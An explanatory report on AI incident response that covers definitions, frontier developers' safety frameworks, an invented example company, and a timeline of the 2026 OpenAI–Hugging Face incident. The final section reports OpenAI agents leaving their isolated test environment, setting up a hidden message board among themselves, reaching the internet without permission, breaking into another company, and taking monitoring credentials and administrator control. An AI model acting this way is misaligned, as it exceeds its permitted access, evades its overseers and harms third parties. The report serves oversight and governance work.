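# How AI developers turn executive safety commitments into operational incident response

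## What an AI safety incident is and who responds to it

Leaders of companies that build advanced AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publicly promise to watch for dangerous behaviour in their models, stop it when it appears and report it. These promises are called safety commitments. Since 2023, several developers have published their commitments on the most serious risks in documents called safety frameworks. Most of these frameworks concern weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI systems that act on their own, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

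Executives make safety commitments, but the work of keeping them usually falls to engineers, investigators and on-call staff (employees who take turns being reachable at any hour), often within hours of the first sign of trouble. Incident response prepares them by establishing in advance who takes charge, what they may switch off and whom they must tell. Much of it comes from firefighters and from engineers who keep large websites running, and it does not fit AI perfectly. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes current practice as fragmented and sometimes improvised.

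### Incidents and near misses

A safety incident is an event in which an AI system, or someone's use of it, causes harm or defeats a safeguard, so that the developer has to act. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. People disagree about whether near misses should count as incidents. The answer matters because staff tend to record, investigate and report only the events they count as incidents.

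*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares competing definitions of an AI incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, requires actual harm, such as injury, disrupted infrastructure or violated rights, and uses the term "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to such harm. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" in much the same way. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near harm. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, falls between these definitions. Most of its "critical safety incidents" involve death, injury or catastrophe, but one kind requires no harm. It occurs when a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

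Older industries mostly count near misses as incidents. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) recounts that international aviation rules require near misses to be investigated under a no-blame principle, and that the Basel II banking rules treat them as data for managing risk. A near miss exposes a weakness before it causes harm, but the volume of near misses makes them hard to handle. Sidhu and colleagues point out that human operators already have to sort through large numbers of automated alerts. Sidhu and colleagues also know of no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses.

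Once staff recognise an incident, they give it a severity level, which determines whom the company calls and how fast. Many companies number the levels, with 1 for the most severe. Escalation means passing a warning or a decision to someone with more authority or expertise. A company can also set triggers in advance, which are conditions that oblige staff to begin a response, so that staff don't always have to judge for themselves when to start.

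### Firefighters and website engineers

Between 22 September and 4 October 1970, 17 major wildfires burned half a million acres of southern California, destroyed nearly 700 structures and killed 16 people. The fire services cooperated willingly, but *FIRESCOPE* (Chase, 1980) explains that they had no central source of information, used too many radio frequencies and had different words for the same things. The US Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)* adds that lines of authority were unclear and that too many people reported to one supervisor.

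Congress paid for research, and seven federal, state and local agencies worked on a common method, the Incident Command System. A single incident commander normally directs the response while it lasts. Agencies choose that person for qualifications and experience, whatever their usual rank. Everybody else has exactly one supervisor, and the organisation grows only as far as the emergency demands. The agencies agreed on common terms in 1976, and by 1981 they were using the system more and more for emergencies other than fires, according to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*. Chase attached a condition that is easy to overlook: the method presumes that agencies use the shared vocabulary every day, and don't save it for disasters. (One of the seven agencies, California's Office of Emergency Services, now receives AI developers' incident reports under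 SB 53.)

Google adapted the system for computer failures. Its version, described in *Managing Incidents*, has an incident commander, a communications lead, a planning lead and an operations lead. Only the operations lead's team may change the computer system during an incident. In an invented story that shows why, an engineer called Mary is struggling with failing datacentres when a colleague, Malcolm, installs a change he thinks will help, without telling her. The servers restart and then crash, although everyone was doing their job as they saw it. Google advises declaring an incident as soon as the problem needs a second team, customers can see it, or an hour of concentrated work has failed to solve it.

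Google didn't always follow that advice. Its *Incident Response* describes a 2017 fault in Google Home speakers. On 22 May an on-call developer noticed that the devices were fetching voice-recognition files every 30 minutes instead of once a day, and he stopped the release. His team blamed a known bug, raised a usage limit and resumed the release. It reached every device on 3 June, and users lost half of their requests over that weekend, but nobody declared an incident at any point.

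Google's *Introduction* to on-call work says an alert should wake a person only when that person has to act immediately. It also says a shift of 8 to 12 hours should bring no more than two events, so that the engineer can handle each one properly and write it up. Google found that using written steps for a known kind of incident, called runbooks here and "playbooks" at Google, made repairs roughly three times as fast as improvising. It also found that about 70% of outages came from changes to a live system, which helps explain why engineers so often try a rollback, a return to the earlier version, first.

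The next step after the repair is the post-mortem, a written review of the timeline, the causes and the promised fixes (corrective actions). Google's *Postmortem Culture* recommends writing it without blaming individuals, because people who expect punishment stop reporting problems. The company traces this practice to healthcare and avionics.

### How AI incidents differ from outages and breaches

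In an outage, a service stops working. In a security breach, an intruder gets into a system, and the system's operator is the victim. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes security, which protects the AI system from malicious outsiders, from safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system. One event can be both a security breach and a safety incident. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) from OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

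The harm in an AI safety incident may lie entirely in what the model writes or does, while every server runs normally. Security teams traditionally sort incidents by whether they damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, but a chatbot can give dangerous instructions without damaging any of these. In guidance for other defenders, Microsoft warns that staff who lack a category for such harms will file them under "other" and lose useful information. Severity is also hard to judge, because a monitoring tool may not distinguish a wrong answer about medicine from a wrong answer in a quiz.

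Incidents often trigger no automated alert. A company whose monitoring is not set up to detect strange outputs may first hear of them from customers or social media. Sidhu and colleagues cite *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) for the finding that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That study did not look specifically at harmful model behaviour, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often monitors miss it.

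Investigators then look for the cause, which they can sometimes find quickly. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company attributed this to a change in the model's standing instructions. When the cause lies in training, investigators may find several contributing factors and no single defect. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. Repeating a prompt may not reproduce the bad answer, so one successful test after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. With agents, investigators have to reconstruct a whole sequence of steps, and the privacy settings that limit what a company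 records about its users also limit the evidence.

The GPT-4o update also shows how experts can disagree about whether anything is wrong. OpenAI reported in its review that pre-release tests generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the release checks specifically tested for flattery, so OpenAI had no measurement to support the testers' unease.

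Some of this is a matter of degree. The Google Home engineers also misread the cause, and customers' complaints piled up before the fault got top priority. But nobody at Google had to argue about whether a speaker that answers with an error message is broken, whereas with a chatbot that flatters people, that question may be the main point of disagreement.

### Who controls what

Developers organise themselves differently, and the names of teams vary. The groups below are typical.

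| Group | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Board of directors | The appointment of the chief executive and the oversight of major risks; it rarely acts within hours |
| Executives | Safety commitments, budgets and usually the final word on releasing or withdrawing a model |
| Safety advisers | Risk assessments and recommendations, usually without the power to decide |
| Research | Training and testing, and so the lasting repair |
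| Infrastructure | Servers, access and release tools, including the means to restore an earlier version |
| Abuse investigators | Reviews of suspicious conversations and accounts, and bans |
| Legal | Advice on reporting duties and on which evidence to keep |
| Communications | Statements to users and the press |

Escalation matters because abuse investigators may see a problem that only researchers understand and only infrastructure engineers can stop. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, offers a sample division of labour in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). In it, engineers declare the incident and take the model offline, and the incident commander is accountable for both steps. Lawyers advise before the model goes offline and are accountable for public statements, which communications staff write.

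The sample has no column for executives or the board, so it doesn't show who may overrule the incident commander. In *Deployment corrections*, an early response plan for AI developers, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) insist that a company define decision-making authority in writing, but they also decline to recommend how to divide it. This omission matters more for an AI developer than it might for a website, because withdrawing a flagship model can cost a great deal of money and cut off customers who depend on it, and executives will want a say.

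### Six steps, and an invented incident

A safety commitment passes through six steps: promise, signal, decision, action, report and review. O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar process in four stages (preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up). The six-step version separates decision from action because different people often handle them, and report from review because informing outsiders is a different job from learning inside the company.

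The chief executive of Marlow, a hypothetical developer, promises to withdraw any update that puts users' health at risk. That promise is too general for an on-call employee to act on, so the safety staff define a trigger. The on-call investigator must open an incident after three confirmed conversations in one day in which the assistant encourages a dangerous medical choice.

On a Monday in April, Marlow releases an update that makes its assistant warmer. The servers run normally and satisfaction ratings rise. On Wednesday afternoon, a customer-support worker reads two complaints that the assistant congratulated someone for giving up prescribed medicine. If she filed them as complaints about tone, Marlow would fail to keep its safety promise even though nobody had broken a rule. Instead, she sends them to the abuse investigators, who confirm both and find eleven more conversations like them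 from the same day.

The on-call investigator opens an incident at severity 2, and an infrastructure engineer becomes incident commander. A researcher says that the previous version also gave such answers occasionally. A safety adviser replies that thirteen in a day is more than occasional, and a product manager mentions the ratings. Graphs can't settle the disagreement, and only the chief technology officer may withdraw a model at Marlow, so the incident commander raises the severity to 1 and escalates. The chief technology officer orders a rollback at half past seven that evening.

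The investigators first save copies of the conversations. Infrastructure engineers then follow the runbook and have the previous version running again by a quarter past eight. Researchers ask it each of the thirteen users' questions dozens of times, because a single good answer would be weak evidence.

The next morning, the lawyers ask whether the company must notify any authority. They know of no injury, so they treat the event as a near miss that falls outside both the European and the Californian definitions. Communications staff publish a short notice and write to the thirteen users. One of them replies from hospital. The event is now an incident with a victim, so the lawyers reconsider whether the company must notify an authority.

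The incident commander finishes the post-mortem twelve days after the rollback, within the one to two weeks CoSAI suggests for a review. She concludes that training had rewarded the model for agreeing with people, probably in combination with two other changes, and that nobody had tested the update on medical questions. As a corrective action, the head of research agrees to add such a test by 1 June. Whether it is added on time may depend on whether someone is assigned to check.

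## What published safety frameworks promise about incidents

Real developers' safety frameworks go into more detail than the promise that Marlow's invented chief executive made. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published a framework. (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

Most of these companies' promises concern the time before a release. A company names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, tests new models for it, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that has it. Staff can do this work over weeks. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month.

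During an incident, staff have far less time and need to know who may restrict the model and how soon. Companies publish much less about these procedures.

They also revise what they publish, so an old promise may no longer hold. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of all twelve companies' frameworks. These were the latest from six of the companies as of September 2026:

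| Company | Document | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | 8 July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, version 2 | 24 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 15 April 2025 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | 17 April 2026 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 | 7 April 2026 |
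| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 June 2026 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | February 2025 |

Companies often leave changes to their frameworks out of their own summaries. Zhu compared consecutive versions promise by promise and checked whether each company's summary disclosed the important changes. The summaries omitted or only vaguely mentioned 64% of these changes, and 78% of those to promises about governance, which include who is in charge of what. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it was "adjusting" how often it reviews its framework, when it had gone from every six months to every twelve. If vague mentions count as disclosure, the overall figure falls to 30%. When companies altered an existing promise, they weakened, removed or relocated it about three times in four.

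Language models did much of the sorting for this study, and no second person checked it independently, so the exact percentages could easily change. The individual examples are still easy to verify, because Zhu prints the old and new wording side by side.

### Anthropic's missing promise

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in May 2025. Under the heading "Readiness", Anthropic promised to develop internal safety procedures for incident scenarios and named three of them:

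- pausing training because a model has reached a dangerous level of ability
- responding to a security incident involving model weights, the files that make up a trained model
- responding to severe jailbreaks or vulnerabilities in released models, if necessary by restricting access

A jailbreak is a way of wording requests to bypass a model's safeguards. The company also promised to run exercises so that staff could practise before a real emergency.

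The governance commitments in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) do not include this promise. Anthropic probably dropped it when rewriting the whole policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. The later revisions listed on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) are narrow, and Zhu traced the first of them in full and found no promise removed.

By then Anthropic had also published the Frontier Compliance Framework, released in December 2025 to meet California's SB 53. Anthropic described it as covering, among other things, how the company responds to safety incidents. The Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Anthropic (2026) described the same division between the two documents in July. Incident response is therefore covered by the compliance framework, where it may also carry more legal weight.

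It is less clear whether the "Readiness" promise moved there. Zhu quotes a passage from the July 2026 version in which Anthropic lists "incident response tabletop exercises" among its security measures. In these exercises, staff talk through how they would respond to an imagined emergency. But the passage is about testing security controls, and Zhu matches it to an older promise about security audits. An exercise about a stolen model would not necessarily prepare staff to pause a training run or deal with a jailbreak. Anthropic's own descriptions of the compliance framework don't mention the three scenarios. The evidence shows that Anthropic kept some exercises, at least for security, but not that it still promises a procedure for each scenario.

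Anthropic has removed the three earlier versions of its compliance framework from the site that hosts it, leaving only a list of changes. The list covers risk thresholds and terminology but has no entry on incident response.

Other promises about released models became looser too. Under the 2025 policy, if Anthropic could not immediately put in place the stronger safeguards a model needed, it would use stopgaps such as blocking some responses, switching to a less capable model for certain subjects or making its monitoring more sensitive. If no stopgap was good enough, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one and, if the inadequate safeguards were for security, delete the model's weights. Zhu found that version 3.0 dropped the promise to delete weights. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its current protections and to report noteworthy departures from them,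 generally in its next Risk Report, a public assessment issued every three to six months.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic does name a person who is responsible for the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 3.4, this officer:

- proposes updates to the policy
- approves decisions to develop or release models, based on risk assessments
- reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy
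- oversees how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources
- receives and addresses reports that the company may have broken the policy
- makes judgment calls about what the policy means

The list is open-ended, so Anthropic could give the officer other duties, but the listed ones involve managing a policy rather than directing an emergency response. An incident commander has to be reachable at any hour and know who can restart which servers. The officer's power to approve releases presumably gives them a say in withdrawing a model, but the list doesn't mention withdrawal.

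In 2025 the officer personally had to notify the board promptly of any breach of the policy that posed a material risk. Now the company as a whole promises to notify the board once it has substantiated a report and found a material safety risk. The board should still hear about a serious breach, but a reader can no longer tell who is responsible for notifying it.

### OpenAI's fast-track

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains the company's main published rules on who decides how to respond to a model's risks. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff, reviews evidence about those risks and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision, and the board of directors can reverse it.

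This process suits a planned release, when there is time to prepare a report for the group. OpenAI added a "fast-track" so that staff can ask the group to deal urgently with a severe risk that develops quickly. Leadership can also decide without the group, so a slow or divided group can't block an urgent response.

If OpenAI's staff learned late on a Saturday that a released model was helping people carry out a dangerous attack, the chief executive could order a rollback immediately and consult the group on Monday. The chief executive could also use the same power to leave the model running without hearing the group's advice. The board could then step in, but only if someone told the directors, and the model might have been running for days by then.

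OpenAI's fast-track gets advice to leadership sooner, but it doesn't let the group restrict a model by itself, and OpenAI set no deadline in hours for it. The company may well have more precise internal rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI reported having escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations.

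### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA

Google DeepMind once named three councils that could approve its plan for responding when a model came close to a dangerous ability. In September 2025, according to Zhu, it replaced their names with "appropriate governance function". An employee with a worrying finding would have to ask around to find out who that was. The same revision removed a list of what the company's monitoring after release would draw on. But in the next revision, in April 2026, Google DeepMind strengthened more promises than it weakened. The Future of Life Institute had found no incident reporting framework at the company as of November 2025.

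Meta's clearest change is to its rules on release, but it also affects incident response. In 2025 the company said it would not release a model that it rated a "high" risk. Since April 2026 it may release one if it has strong evidence that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower, even when people try to defeat them. Because those safeguards protect the public from a high risk, Meta's staff will need a way to restrict the model quickly if one fails, which they wouldn't have needed for a model that was never released.

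xAI published the most concrete emergency steps of the four. In its August 2025 framework, the company described what it might do on learning of an imminent and seriously harmful event. It would notify law enforcement and cut off the user accounts involved. If keeping a system running would unjustifiably raise the chance of catastrophe, it would shut the system down temporarily while it worked out a narrower response. Afterwards it would conduct a post-mortem. This covers most of an incident in a few sentences, although xAI did not name the person who would order the shutdown.

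xAI has revised its framework twice since then and published no account of either revision. Zhu counted 44 important changes in the June 2026 version alone. One of them removed a number. xAI had previously accepted a model for release only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. It now applies general criteria for acceptable risk. The old limit was lax, but anybody with the test results could tell whether a model had passed. Staff who must decide whether a risk is "acceptable" may disagree, and they will probably disagree more when withdrawing the model would be expensive.

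NVIDIA's February 2025 framework, which the company has not replaced, gives separate risk management teams the authority to intervene in development schedules and product launches. Many frameworks are vague about whether people other than those building the product have that authority.

### How the frameworks score

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risk, made the most detailed comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median total was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

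One criterion concerned escalation procedures. NVIDIA scored 75%. Anthropic, G42 (a technology company in the United Arab Emirates) and xAI scored 50%, and OpenAI scored 25%. Five companies scored 10% or less. A low score here would worry an on-call employee more than a low total would, because a company can describe its tests for biological weapons at length without telling that employee whom to call.

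Stelling and colleagues also looked for an executive specifically responsible for risk. The median score was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and only three other companies mentioned a similar role.

These scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so a company with excellent private procedures would score badly if its public framework was thin, and a company could score well with a well-written framework that it ignores. They graded mostly whether a promise was present and less how good it was, and they had to use judgment in awarding points. Some scores are also out of date because, by Zhu's list, six of the twelve companies have issued new versions since the study came out in December 2025: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. For example, Anthropic's 50% for escalation predates the version without the "Readiness" promise.

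A newer study, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap using a different method, borrowed from safety engineers who apply it to early designs. The researchers combined the public documents of several developers into a description of one typical company, then asked who performs each safety action and what information that person gets back. They focused on AI agents that write code inside the company.

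The public documents were fairly detailed about monitoring and access controls but gave much less detail about who is in charge. Carlucci and colleagues found no named person or body with the authority to pause or restrict a system, and none responsible for reporting incidents. They found someone who could temporarily widen a model's use before an audit, but nobody with the matching power to narrow it.

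Because the company in this study is a composite, the finding doesn't apply equally to every developer. OpenAI, for example, states that its leadership makes the final decision. Carlucci and colleagues also stress that a company may have assigned these jobs without announcing it. Still, outsiders reading the public record would struggle to tell who can switch a model off.

### Turning one promise into instructions

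In 2025, Anthropic promised to develop procedures for "responding to severe jailbreaks or vulnerabilities in deployed models, including restricting access", with access restricted only in emergencies it couldn't otherwise mitigate. Turning this promise into instructions an on-call employee can use takes much more work.

To carry this out, staff would need at least a trigger, an owner who runs the response, someone with the authority to restrict the model, a deadline, a list of actions and a record of what happened. The middle column below draws on the whole 2025 policy. The last column is invented and shows how Marlow might fill the gaps.

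| What staff need | Does Anthropic's 2025 text supply it? | What Marlow might write |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Partly. The jailbreak must be "severe", but there is no test of severity. | An investigator gets prohibited help with a weapon in three out of five attempts. |
| Owner | No. | The on-call investigator opens the incident, and an incident commander takes over within 30 minutes. |
| Authority | Not for this case. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may approve stopgaps in a related one. | The incident commander may block a subject. Only the chief technology officer may withdraw the model. |
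| Deadline | Partly. Anthropic must fix the problem "promptly enough" to avoid meaningfully helping an attacker. | Block the subject within two hours, or escalate. |
| Action | Yes, in outline. Fix the weakness, and restrict access if nothing else works. | Block the subject, suspend the accounts involved, then roll back if the jailbreak still works. |
| Record | Partly. Anthropic mentions keeping any necessary logs. | Save the conversations before changing anything, and finish a post-mortem within two weeks. |

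The lack of clear authority to restrict a model could cause the most trouble. Anthropic gave its chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer power over stopgaps for a model that needs stronger safeguards than the company can put in place immediately. Employees could reasonably disagree about whether this covers a jailbreak that defeats existing safeguards. Some could argue that it does because the model no longer has the protection it needs, while others could say that the safeguards are in place and only need a repair. The Responsible Scaling Officer settles such questions of interpretation, so staff might have to find the officer before they know who may approve a restriction.

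The deadline has a similar problem. "Promptly enough" is a sensible standard for judging a response afterwards, when investigators know how the attackers used the jailbreak, but nobody knows that during the incident. Marlow's two-hour limit is cruder and will sometimes be too slow or needlessly fast, but engineers can tell during an incident whether they are meeting it.

Anthropic is clearer about how to choose between actions. It said that if several stopgaps would make a model safe enough, it would pick the one that changes customers' experience least. An incident commander could use that rule to choose blocking one topic over withdrawing a whole model, provided the block worked.

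Anthropic may still have been prepared. It promised to write procedures but didn't say it would publish them, and its private documents may fill every row of the table. The exercises would have been a good way to check. If Marlow's staff rehearsed their response to a jailbreak, they might discover that the chief technology officer is on a long flight and that nobody else is authorized to withdraw the model. They could then name a deputy before a real incident.

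### How much to leave open

Companies have reasons for not fixing everything in advance. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It said the extra days had produced better tests. The company concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and lengthened the interval to six months. The delay was minor, but the example shows how a rigid deadline can push staff to rush their work.

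Strict rules can also discourage people from admitting a problem. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives one justification for Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level could force the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause, which gave it a reason not to declare it. Incident response carries the same risk. If every severity 1 incident at Marlow automatically took the flagship model offline, staff would come under pressure to call the next one severity 2.

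Anthropic's main argument for looser promises is that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The company therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The argument is serious when applied to pausing development for months, but much weaker when applied to an incident, because a competitor is unlikely to overtake a company that restores last week's version of its model for a few days.

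Developers also have a reason to keep some details secret. If a developer published the exact number of suspicious requests that triggers an investigation, attackers would know how many they could make without triggering one.

Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be practical while the technology is so uncertain. They object that companies describe their most important actions, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", and often don't make clear who has the final say. Outsiders then can't predict what a company will do or judge whether its plan is adequate. Afterwards they can't tell whether it kept its promise, because almost any response fits "as appropriate".

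Stelling and colleagues also show that companies could promise more by adopting promises other companies already make. They calculated that a company that copied the best existing promise on each criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. On governance, which includes decision-making and oversight, it would score 75%, against a median of 20%.

The companies are right that nobody can list in advance every action a strange new failure might call for, and that some triggers should stay private. But the critics are right that a company can decide who will run the response without foreseeing the incident. Fire services don't know where the next wildfire will start, but they settle beforehand how to choose the person in command. A company can also commit to deciding within a set time, such as four hours, whether to restrict a model, and still leave the decision itself to the judgment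 of the people responding.

In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to share its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and to ask outside reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report. Its governance commitments, however, set no comparable time limit for restricting a model after a safeguard fails.

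## How warnings are noticed or missed: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

A time limit for restricting a model helps only after someone notices that a safeguard has failed. In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days to discover that its AI agents had broken into another company's systems, although some of its staff had seen related warning signs as early as May.

### From a log entry to a declared incident

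Detection begins with logging, the automatic recording of what a system does. Useful logs for an AI agent include the commands it runs and the network connections it makes. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can log this text, called the chain of thought.

Agents produce far more text than anyone could read, so monitoring software scans the logs and raises an alert when it finds something suspicious. Deciding how sensitive to make this monitor is hard. Suppose Marlow, the invented developer, launches 20,000 agents during one shift, and its monitor wrongly flags one in a hundred. The on-call investigator would get 200 false alarms, while Google aims for no more than two events in a shift. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real problems.

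A person then reviews the alert and decides whether it needs a response. The reviewer needs some idea of what normal activity looks like, which is hard to judge in a test where models are supposed to attack something. The reviewer also has to link the alert to others. Odd network traffic one week and a crashed server the next may each look minor, and whoever investigates the crash may never have heard about the traffic.

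Finally, somebody has to declare an incident, which puts an incident commander in charge and brings in people from other teams. If nobody has that duty, everyone who sees the problem may assume that someone else is dealing with it.

### Three warnings in six weeks

In July 2026, OpenAI models working as agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym left their isolated environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

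In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traces the trouble back to 12 May, when, during training, agents that should have been working separately began leaving messages for each other on an internal server. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both problems around that time. OpenAI doesn't say which team it was or whether the team told anyone else.

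The second warning came on Saturday 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists this episode and the May observations among the warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

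The monitoring had worked on 27 June. The tool raised an alert, and people investigated it and correctly identified the source. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice that followed. One plausible explanation is that ExploitGym measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, so responders would expect it to generate traffic that looks like an attack. Once they had traced the alert to the test, they had an explanation for it, and it is easy to treat an alert with an explanation as harmless. (Researchers who study organisations call the gradual acceptance of such signs the normalisation of deviance.)

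A week later, heavy activity by the agents crashed the server. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on Sunday 5 July, and responders found signs that someone had taken administrator control. This time they opened a security incident. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after the incident time in OpenAI's timeline.

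The repair was fast, but it fixed only the security flaws the responders knew about. The incident response leaders did not know about the message board, which on-call staff had found eight days earlier, and did not see why communication between the agents mattered. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, and they started a new message board later that day.

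By then, at least three groups of staff had seen part of the problem. The team in May saw the messages and the internet access, the responders in June saw the messages and the network activity, and the responders in July saw the takeover of the server. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests anyone connected these observations before the breach.

How much blame the staff deserve depends partly on hindsight. In the technical report, OpenAI says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In a blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it says they "should have", and concedes that weaknesses in responding to and escalating early warnings contributed to the incident. "Should have" is more convincing, because by 27 June responders knew that agents were communicating through a channel that OpenAI had never intended.

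OpenAI was able to pause a model when its staff recognised the problem. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that on 20 July OpenAI described a separate case, in which it had paused an unreleased model after it left its isolated environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site.

### How the two companies found out

The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July, and the activity ended on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on Thursday 16 July, that it had detected and responded to the intrusion earlier that week. It had been using a language model to sort its security alerts, and linking several of those alerts exposed the intrusion.

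Hugging Face also announced that it had improved its alerting so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day. The agents had spent a whole weekend inside its systems, and the change suggests that its weekend alerts had previously been slower. OpenAI's alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends. These dates show why a company needs someone available at weekends who has the authority to stop a test, though they don't show that OpenAI had too few people on duty.

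Hugging Face's investigators then tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attacker's logs, but the models' safety filters blocked the material because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies these as Anthropic's models. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

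When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day to ask, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its own data. Hugging Face had described a swarm of agents that seemed to run on software built for security research. OpenAI had been running thousands of agents on a security test the same week and had dealt with a takeover of one of its own servers less than two weeks before. The resemblance was a good reason for OpenAI to check its own records, although it was weak evidence because many others could have built such a system. The technical report doesn't mention anyone checking those records on 17 July.

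OpenAI finally discovered its agents' role in the break-in at Hugging Face after an alert about unusual activity in its own research systems, which agents had begun attacking. Its monitoring tool detected the activity at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, just after 5 a.m. at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. According to OpenAI, these attacks played no part in the break-in. The company reports no alert about the break-in itself, so it might have taken even longer to find out if its agents had stopped after 13 July.

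Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's machines.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face so it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of its own incident. It had also found the name of OpenAI's server during its investigation. Each company had half of the evidence, and they connected the two halves only by talking to each other. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the same sequence, based on a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference.

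When OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July, it wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught its agents breaking into Hugging Face, an impression that the technical report corrects.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
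| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices at around this time | |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 32 |
| 5 July | Responders open a security incident after an outage | 8 |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | 2 |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | 1 |
| 11 July | Agents first extract data from Hugging Face's servers | 3 |
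| 13 July | The intrusion ends | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 3 |
| 19 July | A further alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests | 3 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face | 1 |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | 1 |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model | 4 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | 32 |

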